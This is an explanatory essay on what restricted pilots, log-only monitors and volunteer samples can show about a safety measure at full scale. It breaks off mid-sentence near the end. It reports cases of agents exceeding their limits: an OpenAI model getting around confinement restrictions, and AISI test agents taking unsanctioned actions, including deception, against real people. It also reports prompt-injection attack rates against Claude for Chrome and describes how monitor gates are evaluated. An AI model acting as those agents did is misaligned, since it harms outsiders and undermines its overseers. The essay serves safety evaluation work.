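# What a restricted pilot can show about a safety measure at full scale

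## What a restricted pilot is and what it is asked to prove

A pilot is a real but limited use of a system or measure, run at least partly to learn whether to extend it. For example, a government may try a new benefit rule in a few districts before making it national law. An AI company may give a product to a thousand customers before releasing it to millions. Full deployment is the wider use being considered, with all the intended users and places, every capability enabled and the full volume of work. A safety measure is a rule, device, monitor or procedure meant to reduce harm. Someone who pilots a safety measure wants to know how much harm it would prevent in full deployment, but has to infer this from a setting that was deliberately made less risky.

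Jowell (2003), in *Trying It Out*, a review of government pilots for the UK Cabinet Office, defined piloting as rigorous early evaluation of a policy, before national roll-out and while the policy is still open to adjustment. He found that many government pilots did not meet this definition. The policy must still be open to adjustment because a pilot run after ministers have fixed the date of the national launch is just the first stage of that launch.

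European law has a near equivalent for AI. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the definitions page of the EU's AI Act, describes "testing in real-world conditions" as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The test plan must state where the testing takes place, which people it covers and how long it lasts. The Act does not separately require the plan to list which of the system's powers the tester has switched off, although a careful provider could include that under "methodology".

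### Limits on the system, the measure and the users

A withheld power is an action that is possible in full deployment but disabled in the pilot. For example, a developer might cut off internet access for an AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out tasks by clicking, typing or running commands. The agent then cannot send a private file to a stranger, so the pilot will record no leaks whether or not the agent is prone to them. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes a real case from August 2025. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a browser extension that let Claude click buttons and fill in forms for the user, but blocked it from some high-risk categories of site, including financial services.

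Developers can also restrict the safety measure itself by running it in log-only mode, where it records what it would have done but does not act. A monitor, for example, logs that it would have stopped the agent, and the agent carries on. Medicine has done this for some time under the names "silent trial" and "shadow mode". *The silent trial* reports one on a model that predicts obstructive hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney behind a blockage, in infants. The model ran on new patients in real time, but clinicians could not see its predictions, so the trial put no patient's care at risk. The model's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random affected patient above a random unaffected one) dropped from 0.90 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. The team found that the patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the format of the images had all shifted. After corrections, the model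 scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent datasets.

Log-only mode cannot show how people react when the measure acts. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, the evaluators hid the AI's output from radiologists, which removed any risk of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, but also made it impossible to measure. A log-only monitor on an AI agent has the same gap. The log lists the actions the monitor would have stopped, but not what the agent would have tried next or whether users would have clicked "continue" without reading. Readers may also need to check what a team means by log-only mode, since *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review of how hospitals deploy AI, found this silent phase useful as a bridge to live use but not yet standardised.

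A pilot can also limit users, places and time. Anthropic opened its pilot to 1,000 Max plan subscribers, who joined through a waitlist. It wanted trusted testers who were comfortable with Claude acting on their behalf and whose set-ups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. This is a sensible way to protect people, but it also mostly excludes those whom a failure could harm most.

### Internal and external validity

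A pilot's result can be misread in two ways. The measure may not have caused the improvement, or it may have caused it in the pilot but would not do so elsewhere. Internal validity is the soundness of the causal claim within the study. External validity is how far the result holds for other people, places, versions of the measure and outcomes. Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), in *External Validity*, trace the distinction to Campbell in 1957 and think that social scientists have since focused heavily on internal validity. Of the more than 1,000 articles they coded from 12 journals, about 65% mentioned external validity in some form, but very few had a dedicated discussion of it.

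Random assignment is the standard way to get internal validity. If a coin toss decides which tasks a monitor covers, the monitored and unmonitored tasks differ only by chance and by the monitoring. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) states that a sound causal result does not by itself extend to other populations, tasks, organisations or versions of the AI system, or show that the effect will last beyond the study period.

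To locate the gaps between the pilot and full deployment, let $Y$ be the outcome, say the number of incidents on a task, $T$ the version of the safety measure, $c$ the setting, and $P$ the people in the pilot and the tasks they bring. Stars mark the same things in full deployment, and 0 means the measure is absent.

$$\Delta_{\text{pilot}} = \mathbb{E}_{P}\,[\,Y(T,c) - Y(0,c)\,]$$

$$\Delta_{\text{full}} = \mathbb{E}_{P^*}\,[\,Y^*(T^*,c^*) - Y^*(0,c^*)\,]$$

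Randomisation inside the pilot gives a good estimate of $\Delta_{\text{pilot}}$, the measure's effect in the pilot. The decision depends on $\Delta_{\text{full}}$, its effect at full scale, which can differ because the people, the setting, the version of the measure or the outcome differs.

All four changed in the case of Claude for Chrome, or could have.

- **People.** The pilot had 1,000 trusted testers, and the product then went to a wider public.
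- **Setting.** Financial sites, blocked in the pilot, are now open to Claude if the user gives permission, according to Anthropic's later safety guide. The company has handed back a withheld power.
- **Version.** At the wider release Anthropic compared "improved safeguards" with the original ones, so the measure that most users got was not the one that the testers had tried.
- **Outcome.** The published figures are success rates for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions to the AI in a web page or email. They come from Anthropic's own staged attacks and are not a count of harm to users.

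Across 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, the original safeguards cut the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, they cut it from 35.7% to zero. The later guide gives a rate of less than 0.08% for a newer model, against a test that combines attack techniques known to work. Security has probably improved a good deal, but dividing 11.2% by 0.08% to get a 140-fold improvement would be misleading, because the model, the safeguards and the attacks all differ between the two figures.

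Findley and colleagues also distinguish generalisability, which is inference from a sample to the population it came from, from transportability, which is inference to a different population and is usually harder. Suppose a firm runs a pilot with volunteers from among its present customers. It is generalising if it applies the result to the rest of those customers, and transporting if it applies the result to payments that the agent could not make during the pilot, because it has no examples of that kind of task. Applying the result to next year's customers is also transporting, and Findley and colleagues point out that nobody can verify an inference about the future at the time of the study, whatever its design. Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, calls this problem "temporal validity" and argues that the error from it grows with the speed at which the thing under study changes. The problem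 therefore matters for pilots of AI agents, which change fast.

Whether small trials predict large-scale results is partly an empirical question, and machine learning offers some evidence. Developers cannot afford to train a huge model many times, so they train small ones and extrapolate. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, cite a team that accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. They also cite several cases in which such predictions held only while the mix of training data stayed the same. They conclude that small experiments alone cannot establish whether results carry over to a larger scale, and that this requires further experiments at the larger scale. The analogy with pilots is loose, since a pilot usually reduces the number of users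 and leaves the model unchanged, but a pilot's own data likewise cannot establish whether its results will hold at full scale.

### Finding failures and certifying their absence

People run pilots to show either that a failure can happen or that it happens rarely enough to tolerate, if at all. A single case is enough to show that it can happen. Showing that it is rare or absent takes many cases that resemble full deployment, along with some assurance that an observer would have noticed the failure.

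OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) contains both kinds of evidence. OpenAI gave some of its own staff access to a model built to work unattended for long periods. Under monitoring, the model got around restrictions meant to confine it. The company's existing evaluations had not caught this behavior, and learning from it required no control group or representative sample. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added a monitor that can pause a session, and restored limited access. It reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after that.

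That last statement is a clean result: a pilot or test in which no one observed harm of the kind in question. Such a result is useful, but how useful depends on how many sessions the staff ran, how hard those sessions were and how much the monitor misses. OpenAI gathered some evidence on the monitor's misses by replaying a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before but still missed some, and OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be low in severity. OpenAI kept the monitoring on, which was the right response because the strength of the clean result was unknown.

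Restrictions weaken a pilot's evidence of safety more than its evidence of failure. Suppose an agent that cannot send email deletes a user's files during a pilot. It could presumably delete them with email switched on too, so the failure is evidence about full deployment. If the agent instead deletes nothing and leaks nothing, the missing deletions are some evidence of good behaviour, but the missing leaks are hardly any, because the agent lacked the obvious means of leaking. Evidence of failure is less reliable when the restriction itself provokes the failure, as when an agent breaks out of a confined environment to reach something that full deployment would have given it. Such a failure still shows what the agent is willing to do when blocked, but its frequency in the pilot is a poor guide to its frequency later.

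One pilot often has to both find failures and provide evidence that they are absent. Anthropic wanted its testers to find new attacks and unsafe behaviour that controlled tests lack. It also meant to widen access as it built confidence through the preview, and that confidence needs evidence of absence. A thousand people browsing normally for a while are well suited to finding failures, but they may be far too few to show that a harm is absent, depending on how rare and how bad it is.

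### An invented pilot

No company ran the pilot that follows. It is an invented example, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

A developer has an AI agent that does office tasks, and a monitor that watches the agent and can pause a session. Over four weeks, 1,000 volunteers give the agent 60,000 tasks, or three per person on each of 20 working days. The developer has disabled payments and outgoing email. The monitor is on for a random half of the tasks. Reviewers look for incidents, meaning harmful actions that the user did not ask for, without knowing whether the monitor was on.

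| | Monitor on | Monitor off |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Incidents | 24 | 60 |
| Incidents per 1,000 tasks | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Serious incidents | 0 | 0 |

The monitor cut incidents by 60%. If incidents are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 75%, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. A "serious" incident can be defined roughly as it is on the European Commission's page, which includes death, serious harm to health and serious harm to property.

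*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for stating a result without overstating it. The template is meant for trials that randomise people, but it needs little change for this pilot. Here the result would read: over four weeks, on volunteers' office tasks that involved no payments or email, this version of the monitor lowered incidents to 0.8 per 1,000 tasks, from 2.0 with no monitor. Any claim beyond that scope needs additional evidence.

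At full deployment, the developer expects 2 million tasks a day, all with the monitor on. That is about 670 times the pilot's daily volume, and the entire pilot equals 3% of one day's tasks. One task in ten, or 200,000 a day, will use payments or email. If the pilot's incident rates held at that scale, there would be 4,000 incidents a day without the monitor and 1,600 with it.

The developer wants to know whether the monitor will keep harm to an acceptable level once every power is switched on and every customer is admitted. Concluding that it will requires several separate inferences.

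1. The monitor caused the drop in incidents during the pilot. Random assignment supports this inference and none of those below.
2. The monitor also works on payments and email. The pilot has no such tasks, so it lacks overlap with full deployment, and without further assumptions the data can at most put bounds on the answer.
3. The monitor works as well for people who would not have volunteered. Reweighting, which counts each group in proportion to its share of full deployment, can help if the pilot included some of each group.
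4. Serious incidents are rare enough to accept at 2 million tasks a day. Zero in 60,000 sets an upper limit on their rate, and that limit is not zero.
5. The monitor keeps its effect when it covers every task, although users, attackers and the staff who handle its pauses may all behave differently by then.
6. The result still holds once the developer has updated the agent, the monitor or both.

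## When powers are withheld

In the invented pilot, the developer switched off payments and outgoing email, which one task in ten will use at full deployment. The agent therefore could not have paid the wrong person in any of the pilot's 60,000 tasks. A longer pilot, or one with a million volunteers, would only add more tasks without payments or outgoing email.

What the pilot lacks is overlap, which holds when every situation and action in full deployment also occurred in the pilot with some frequency. The economists Heckman and Vytlacil, in *Structural Equations, Treatment Effects, and Econometric Policy Evaluation*, write one form of it as an assumption:

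$$0 < \Pr(D=1 \mid X) < 1$$

Here $D=1$ means that a person received the treatment, and $X$ is what the analyst knows about that person. Among people with the same $X$, some must have received the treatment and others not, or there is nothing to compare. The invented pilot meets this condition for every kind of task in it, because the monitor was assigned to half the tasks by coin toss.

Carrying the result over to full deployment also requires that $p(x)$, the share of pilot tasks of kind $x$, be above zero wherever $p^*(x)$, the share at full deployment, is above zero. For payments, $p(x)$ is zero. Reweighting multiplies each pilot task by $p^*(x)/p(x)$, so it can correct for a pilot with too few payments, but with none it divides by zero.

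A regression fitted to filing and calendar tasks will still give a predicted incident rate for payments. That prediction comes from the shape of curve the analyst chose, and the pilot has no data to check it against.

### Three policy questions

Heckman and Vytlacil begin from three tasks that they regard as central to economics, and Heckman (2008), in *Econometric Causality*, gives them the labels P1, P2 and P3. Applied to the monitor, they are:

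- P1, evaluating an intervention that took place. Did the monitor reduce incidents during the four weeks? This is the problem of internal validity.
- P2, forecasting what the same intervention would do in another environment. Would the monitor do as well for people who would not have volunteered? This is external validity.
- P3, forecasting an intervention that nobody has tried. What will the monitor do once the agent can spend money?

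Heckman calls P3 a fundamental problem in knowledge, but one that policy analysts have to solve every day. Restoring a withheld power raises P3 because this agent has never been able to pay anyone under this monitor, though it can look like P2 because the monitor is the same and only the tasks have changed. A robotaxi that has driven only on city streets presents the same problem when it first enters a freeway. If another company had run a similar agent with payments enabled and published its incidents, the developer could use those figures. The problem would then be closer to P2, though the developer would still have to ask whether the two companies' customers are alike.

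P3 sometimes has an answer. Heckman and Vytlacil give the example of charging tuition at colleges that have always been free. Nobody has seen students there respond to tuition, but students already face other costs, and those costs vary. If tuition affects the decision to enrol in the same way as a cost the analyst can measure, the response to that cost predicts the response to tuition. This approach requires measured variation in something comparable and an argument that it is comparable.

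For the office agent, the nearest candidates would be fake payments to dummy accounts, or emails that the agent "sends" but that stay in a queue. Either would give the developer data, but it is harder to argue that the data are comparable to what real use would produce, because the agent may act differently if it can tell that the money is fake, and because a dummy payee does not write back with a plausible reason to send more. In the lecture slides *Econometric Causality*, Heckman (2023) writes that evaluators without a structural model are left with a demonstration programme that actually implements the policy, which for a withheld power means switching it on for somebody.

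### Bounding the unknown part

The developer can at least work out how bad the unknown part could be. Let $w$ be the share of tasks that use the withheld powers, $a$ the incident rate in the monitored half of the pilot, and $b$ the unknown rate on tasks that use those powers with the monitor on. The overall rate at full deployment is then

$$R = (1-w)\,a + w\,b$$

With $w = 0.1$ and $a = 0.0008$, the first term is $0.9 \times 0.0008 = 0.00072$. If a task either has an incident or does not, $b$ lies somewhere between 0 and 1, so

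$$0.00072 \le R \le 0.10072$$

At 2 million tasks a day, that is anything from 1,440 incidents to 201,440.

The monitor's effect is even less certain, because the rate on those tasks without the monitor is also unknown. Call it $b_0$, and let $a_0 = 0.002$ be the unmonitored rate in the pilot. The number of incidents prevented per task is

$$E = (1-w)(a_0 - a) + w\,(b_0 - b) = 0.00108 + 0.1\,(b_0 - b)$$

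The difference $b_0 - b$ can be anything from −1 to 1, so $E$ lies between −0.0989 and 0.1011. At the low end, the monitor causes an incident on every payment and email task, and without it there would have been no incidents on those tasks. Nobody believes that, but they reject it because of their own judgement about monitors and payments, not because of anything the pilot showed.

The method goes back to the economist Charles Manski. *DOLCE* (2025), a paper on evaluating decision rules from logged data, credits him, Balke and Pearl with the classical results on what it calls partial identification. The analyst reports the whole range of values consistent with the data instead of a single estimate, then shows how far each added assumption narrows that range.

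More data of the same kind would not narrow this range. With 24 incidents in 30,000 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for $a$ runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0012, which adds roughly 0.0006 of uncertainty to $R$. The unknown $b$ adds 0.1, more than 150 times as much. A pilot ten times the size would cut the uncertainty from $a$ to about a third but would not change the uncertainty from $b$. Heckman insists on this distinction between what one could learn from an unlimited sample and what one can learn from the sample in hand.

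Now suppose the developer assumes that tasks with payments or email are at most 20 times as prone to incidents as ordinary ones. Then $b$ is at most 0.016, and the ceiling on $R$ drops from 0.10072 to $0.00072 + 0.0016 = 0.00232$. The developer has collected no new data, so the forty-fold improvement comes entirely from the assumed factor of 20.

| Assumed limit on $b$ | Ceiling per 1,000 tasks | Ceiling per day |
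|---|---|---|
| Equal to $a$ | 0.80 | 1,600 |
| 5 times $a$ | 1.12 | 2,240 |
| 16 times $a$ | 2.00 | 4,000 |
| 20 times $a$ | 2.32 | 4,640 |
| No limit | 100.72 | 201,440 |

Even with that assumption, the ceiling is above 2.0 per 1,000, the rate the volunteers experienced with no monitor. It drops to 2.0 only if the limit is 16. So if the developer had promised to do no worse than the unmonitored pilot, the case for launching would depend on whether 16 or 20 is the better guess, and the pilot provides no evidence on that.

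Another possible assumption is that the monitor never makes payment and email tasks worse, so that $b$ is no larger than $b_0$. The monitor would then prevent at least 0.00108 incidents per task, or 2,160 a day, but we still wouldn't know how many incidents remain. This assumption could also be false. A monitor that pauses a session after the agent has paid an invoice, but before it has recorded the payment, could easily lead someone to pay twice.

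Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, derive bounds by assuming smoothness, meaning that similar cases have similar outcomes. If $f(x)$ is the expected outcome in case $x$, they assume $|f(x)-f(x')| \le L\,d(x,x')$, where $d$ measures how far apart two cases are and $L$ caps how fast the outcome can change with distance. The ceiling for an unseen case $x$ is then the lowest value of $f(x') + L\,d(x,x')$ among the cases $x'$ that did occur. This would work well if the pilot had capped payments at £50 and the question were about payments of £60. With payments switched off completely, someone has to decide how far a payment is from a deleted file, which is much like choosing the number 20.

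The developer can also change what it plans to launch. *DOLCE* describes a line of work that replaces the policy of interest with one that the existing data cover. Here the developer could launch with payments and email still off, which makes $w$ zero, or it could ration their use. If fewer than about one task in 830 used the withheld powers, the overall rate would stay below 2.0 per 1,000 even if every such task went wrong.

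That last calculation gives a wrong payment the same weight as a misfiled document. If a single bad payment could ruin someone, an average across all tasks is the wrong summary. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes a better-suited rule: a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it depends on. By that rule, 60,000 tasks without payments do not strengthen the claim that payments are safe, however rare payments turn out to be.

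### Support factors

The number 20 needs a basis, and *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), by the philosopher Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie, suggests where to look for one. Cartwright and Hardie point out that a policy hardly ever produces its effect alone. It needs support factors, the other conditions that must be in place for it to work. When a trial finds an effect, enough of these conditions were present where it was run, though often nobody had listed them.

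One of their cases is a nutrition programme that did well in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu but later had little success in Bangladesh. It taught mothers how to feed their children better. In Bangladesh, husbands often did the shopping and mothers-in-law often decided who ate what, so teaching the mothers changed less. The closely spaced emergency refuges on the pilot stretch of England's smart motorways were also a support factor.

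The monitor in the invented pilot also has support factors. Suppose it stops 80% of incidents that consist of a single visible command, such as a mass deletion, and none that build up from several harmless-looking steps. If three quarters of the pilot's incidents were of the single-command kind, it would reduce incidents by 60% overall, which is what the pilot found. If only a quarter of payment incidents are of that kind, because most involve a false invoice that the agent read several steps earlier, the same monitor would reduce payment incidents by 20%. A reader who knows only the 60% figure cannot tell what reduction to expect from a different mix of incidents.

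Deaton, an economist, and Cartwright made the general case in *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials* (2018). A trial can estimate an average effect among its participants with very few assumptions about how the treatment works, which is a large part of its appeal. But applying the result elsewhere requires the very background knowledge that the trial did not need. They want researchers to combine trials with theory and other methods in a cumulative programme to find out why things work. Heckman has a related objection to studies that treat an intervention as a black box, because the results do not add up to knowledge when the intervention's components vary from study to study.

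The econometrician Guido Imbens was more optimistic in his reply in the same journal. He saw the rise of randomised experiments as part of a broader improvement in which economists had become more careful about what identifies a causal effect. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who also replied, welcomed Deaton and Cartwright's stand on trials but was puzzled by how they described the alternatives, since formal rules already existed for deciding when a result from one population can be applied to another.

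Imbens is probably right that practice has improved, but that helps little here, because nobody ran the experiment on payments. Pearl's rules are more useful because they require the analyst to mark which mechanisms differ between the two settings. If the mechanism behind payment incidents differs and nobody has data on it, the rules show that no calculation will fill the gap. Someone then has to argue for a limit on $b$ by going through the support factors one at a time, such as whether staff can reverse a payment after a pause, as they could restore a deleted file, and whether the monitor has access to the invoice or only the click. Other people can at least check those answers, which they can't do with a figure of "20 times" given without reasons.

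### When the safety measure cannot act

Log-only mode withholds powers from the safety measure itself. If the developer had run its monitor in this mode on all 60,000 tasks, it would have seen about 120 incidents and could have counted how many the monitor flagged, but it would not have learned that the monitor cuts incidents by 60%.

*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works out how much of this gap a log can close. A monitor scores each action that an agent proposes, and a gate decides what to do with the score. The log comes from a gate that lets every action run. To find out what a stricter gate would have done, the paper replays each logged episode up to the first step at which the two gates differ. If they never differ, the logged outcome stands. If the stricter gate would have ended the episode, the outcome is known as long as the log records whether any harm came before that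 point and the operator has decided how to count an unfinished task. If the stricter gate would have refused the action and let the agent try again, the log can't show the outcome, because it contains no episode in which the agent acts after a refusal. Overlap fails again here because the measure had no power to refuse.

They tested this on an agent running commands in an isolated environment. A log of 7,200 episodes was not enough to decide whether either of two such retry gates was acceptable. They had also saved the state of the environment, so they could restore each episode at the point where the gate would have refused and run only the rest. This predicted the harm under both gates to within 0.015, a margin they had registered in advance, and led to the same decisions as live tests. It took half as many calls to the agent as a live test would have, though they chose the size of that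 live test afterward and did not count the calls used for the original log.

They also found that when the log recorded only whether harm occurred in an episode, and not at which step, the highest level of harm they had to allow for under a stopping gate rose by as much as 2.5 times. Their predictions failed when the agent's instructions announced the gate. This matters for a log-only pilot because its monitor is easy to keep quiet about, but people soon learn of a monitor that interrupts their work.

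Zhao and colleagues advise logging under the most permissive gate that is still safe, because a log from a loose gate can be used to determine what a stricter stopping gate would do, while a log from a strict gate doesn't show what would have happened after the actions it prevented. A pilot that withholds many powers produces the less useful kind of log, which affects the choice of which pilot to run first.

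Hospitals have the longest record of moving from silent running to live use. CHARTwatch, an early-warning system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, predicts which patients on the general medicine ward will die or need intensive care. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes how it went live. The team planned a four-month silent phase starting in November 2019, then extended it by six months because of the pandemic. During this phase, the hospital changed how it measured troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, and the team had to rescale that input. The team also found the database connections for medications and nurses' notes unreliable and dropped both. A live pilot started in August 2020 with two of the ward's seven medical teams, and the system reached full operation that October.

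The model's AUC was 0.79 on data from the silent phase and 0.76 over the first 19 months of live use. This is a much better result than the infant kidney model's fall to 0.50 in its first silent trial, and it suggests that the silent phase predicted live accuracy fairly well. Other measures changed more. For deterioration within the next 48 hours, the AUC rose from 0.63 in the silent data to 0.75 in live use.

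The small drop in accuracy from 0.79 in silent use to 0.76 in live use does not show that the model got worse. Once doctors act on an alert, some patients who would have died may recover, which lowers the model's measured accuracy because its predictions about them are scored as wrong.

The silent phase also could not show whether staff would respond to alerts or complain about them, because staff received none. The protocol called for frequent checks of vital signs after an alert. In the first months of live use, staff followed it for 65% of alerts in an average week, and later for 74%. Clinicians also complained that a few patients set off a great many alerts, so the team began silencing each patient's alerts after the fifth.

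In 2022, Pou-Prom and colleagues could say only that an evaluation of patient outcomes was under way. Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reports a 26% fall in unexpected deaths after the ward adopted the system. Unity Health runs the hospital, so it is not a neutral source. The study was also not randomised. According to the review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, it compared 13,649 general medicine admissions before and after the change, and used 8,470 admissions to units without alerts to check for wider trends. This design accounts for changes that affected the whole hospital equally, but it is less able to account for changes specific to one ward, and this ward took most of the hospital's COVID-19 patients who did not need intensive care.

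Still, a silent trial of any length could not have produced the 26%. *AI as an intervention*, a paper on validating medical AI, recommends that a silent trial measure something close to the outcome of interest and correlated with it, and that prospective studies, preferably randomised, measure the effect on patients. The same split seems right for monitors on AI agents. A log-only phase is good for finding broken inputs and counting missed detections, but the monitor then has to act on a random share of cases before anyone can say what it prevents.

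### A browser agent regains its powers

In the August 2025 pilot of Claude for Chrome, Anthropic blocked some sites and had Claude ask the user before publishing, buying or sharing personal data. Users could let Claude act with fewer of these checks by opting into an experimental "autonomous mode". All the staged attacks ran in that mode, so the published 11.2% attack success rate with safeguards applies to a configuration that was off by default. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such a tool could be a good idea without complete protection, though he acknowledged that the default settings required much more user involvement.

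In November 2025, Anthropic opened the extension to all subscribers on its Max plan. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes the wider release in 2026, which opened the extension to every paid plan. Claude can now act without approval for each step, while a classifier checks each action against what the user asked for. The user's approval was a safeguard in the pilot, so the wider release both restored a power to the agent and replaced one safety measure with another.

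At each stage Anthropic also changed the attacks it tested against, which makes it possible to see how much a safeguard's measured effect depends on the test:

- On the August 2025 attacks, the original safeguards cut the success rate by about half.
- Against an automated attacker that made 100 attempts in each environment, those original safeguards cut it by about a fifth for one model, Claude Sonnet 4, from 13.8% to 10.7%. The improved safeguards of November 2025 did far better. With Claude Opus 4.5, they brought it from 8.0% down to 1.4%.
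- On a 2026 test with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, people paid to break the defences, the best safeguards available in November 2025 barely helped Opus 4.5. The rate was 17.6% without them and 16.7% with them.

Anthropic also changed its grading method and the model's settings between the second test and the third, so 1.4% and 16.7% are not strictly comparable. Comparisons within each test are fairer, and they show that the same generation of safeguards removed over 80% of successful attacks in the second test but about 5% in the third. The newest safeguards let through no attacks on three current models and 0.3% on a fourth, all of low severity according to Anthropic. These results are excellent for the attacks tested, but the earlier safeguards' decline is a reason to expect worse results against attacks that nobody has yet collected, and Anthropic itself calls prompt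 injection "a moving target".

For ordinary users, the incident rate is roughly the chance that a task meets an attack multiplied by the chance that the attack succeeds. Staged attacks estimate the second factor. A pilot with real users can estimate the first, but only for the sites they can visit, and Anthropic advised its testers to start with sites they trusted. Anthropic did not report in its announcements at the three stages how many real attacks users met. Real-world monitoring contributed to the library of attacks that Anthropic trains against, so the pilot was probably useful for finding failures. The pilot blocked banking sites, so it provided no evidence about them.

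### An evaluation with the powers left on

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a dangerous power, open internet access, instead of withholding it. AISI allowed the access so that agents could download tools, and it also disabled the developers' classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents based on seven different models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, including attempts at deception. The most serious attempts failed, in one case because a human reviewer rejected an agent's submission. AISI found no resulting harm.

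The runs show that this behaviour is possible and can arise without anyone asking for it. No restricted version could have shown this, because with the internet off the count would have been zero for every model. The runs also reveal a weakness in the formula for $R$, which treats $w$ as a fixed property of the work. AISI granted internet access for downloads, so anyone estimating $w$ from the task description would have put the share of runs involving contact with outsiders at zero. But an agent that has a power can use it on tasks that were never supposed to need it, and then even the "ordinary" 90% of tasks may no longer have the pilot's incident rate.

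These runs are a poor basis for estimating how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use. It occurred in ten of 122 runs, or 8%, but that figure averages over very different models. It occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models. The runs were not independent either. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The usual confidence interval for nine out of 43 would therefore be too narrow. The runs were also unrepresentative of ordinary use, because in some of them a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope.

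AISI makes most of these points itself. It says it cannot tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings or when the agent understood that its actions were real. It also stresses that these configurations are not sold to the public. Its runs are evidence that $b_0$, the rate with the power on and the safeguard off, is above zero for some models on some very hard tasks. They give no information about $b$, the rate with the safeguards working, which is needed to decide about ordinary deployment.

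Evidence that would settle such questions may be unobtainable. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation in AI models, and rated none of them high on external validity. They suspect that responsible researchers cannot reach a high rating for the most dangerous properties, because a realistic test would have to allow the harm it is meant to measure. AISI's runs were more realistic than most, and strangers on the internet bore some of the risk. AISI has since decided that evaluators must justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and it is building finer network controls and live monitoring that can block an action as it happens. This is clearly the right response to the incident, but it means future runs will less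 often show what an agent would have done next.

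## Who takes part and where

The 1,000 users in the invented pilot all volunteered, and people who sign up to try an AI agent often already handle software well. Because of this volunteer bias, their results may be a poor guide to everyone else's, even on filing and calendar tasks, which don't need any of the powers the pilot withholds. When companies, hospitals or towns choose whether to host a pilot, a similar error, called site-selection bias, can arise because the places that host pilots differ from those that adopt the measure later. Timing also matters, because officials often start a pilot soon after something has gone wrong. So does the later decision about whether the result is worth publishing.

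### Reweighting the volunteers

Suppose the developer asked each volunteer about past use of AI agents, and 80% were experienced users, compared with 30% of the full user base. Suppose also that experienced and inexperienced users give the agent the same number of tasks per person, so each group's share of tasks matches its share of people.

| | Experienced | Novices | All volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
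| Tasks, monitor on | 24,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| Incidents, monitor on | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Tasks, monitor off | 24,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| Incidents, monitor off | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Rate per task, monitor on | 0.0005 | 0.002 | 0.0008 |
| Rate per task, monitor off | 0.0015 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Reduction | 67% | 50% | 60% |

Novices brought a fifth of the tasks and had half of the monitored incidents. To reweight the result, the developer gives each experienced user's task a weight of 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, and each novice's task a weight of 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. The new rates are

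$$\text{monitor on: } 0.3 \times 0.0005 + 0.7 \times 0.002 = 0.00155$$

$$\text{monitor off: } 0.3 \times 0.0015 + 0.7 \times 0.004 = 0.00325$$

After reweighting, the reduction falls from 60% to 52%, and the monitored incident rate nearly doubles, from 0.0008 to 0.00155 per task. At 2 million tasks a day, that means 3,100 incidents instead of 1,600, if payment and email tasks are no worse than the rest. The estimated number of incidents prevented also rises, from 2,400 a day to 3,400, because novices have more incidents without the monitor. Whether the monitor looks better or worse after reweighting therefore depends on whether the developer promised a percentage reduction or a tolerable number of incidents.

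The correction also makes the estimate less precise, because 70% of it now depends on 12 monitored incidents among novices. The 95% confidence interval for the monitored rate is roughly 0.00075 to 0.00235, or 1,500 to 4,700 incidents a day. The interval for the reduction is about 11% to 74%, compared with 36% to 75% before weighting. A developer who expects many novices later would benefit from recruiting more of them at the start.

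Reweighting also leaves much less margin in the earlier calculation about withheld powers. The overall rate now passes 2.0 per 1,000 if payment and email tasks are more than about four times as prone to incidents as ordinary ones, rather than 16 times.

### The condition behind the correction

Reweighting assumes that volunteers and non-volunteers differ only in ways the developer has measured, so novices who volunteered must represent novices who didn't. That is doubtful, because someone who has never used an agent but joins a waitlist to try one is probably more curious than most novices and may read the warnings more carefully. If the novices who stayed away had a monitored rate of 0.004 instead of 0.002, full deployment would bring 5,900 incidents a day, and the developer could not learn this from the pilot's data.

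The economist Hunt Allcott states a version of the condition formally. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, calls it external unconfoundedness:

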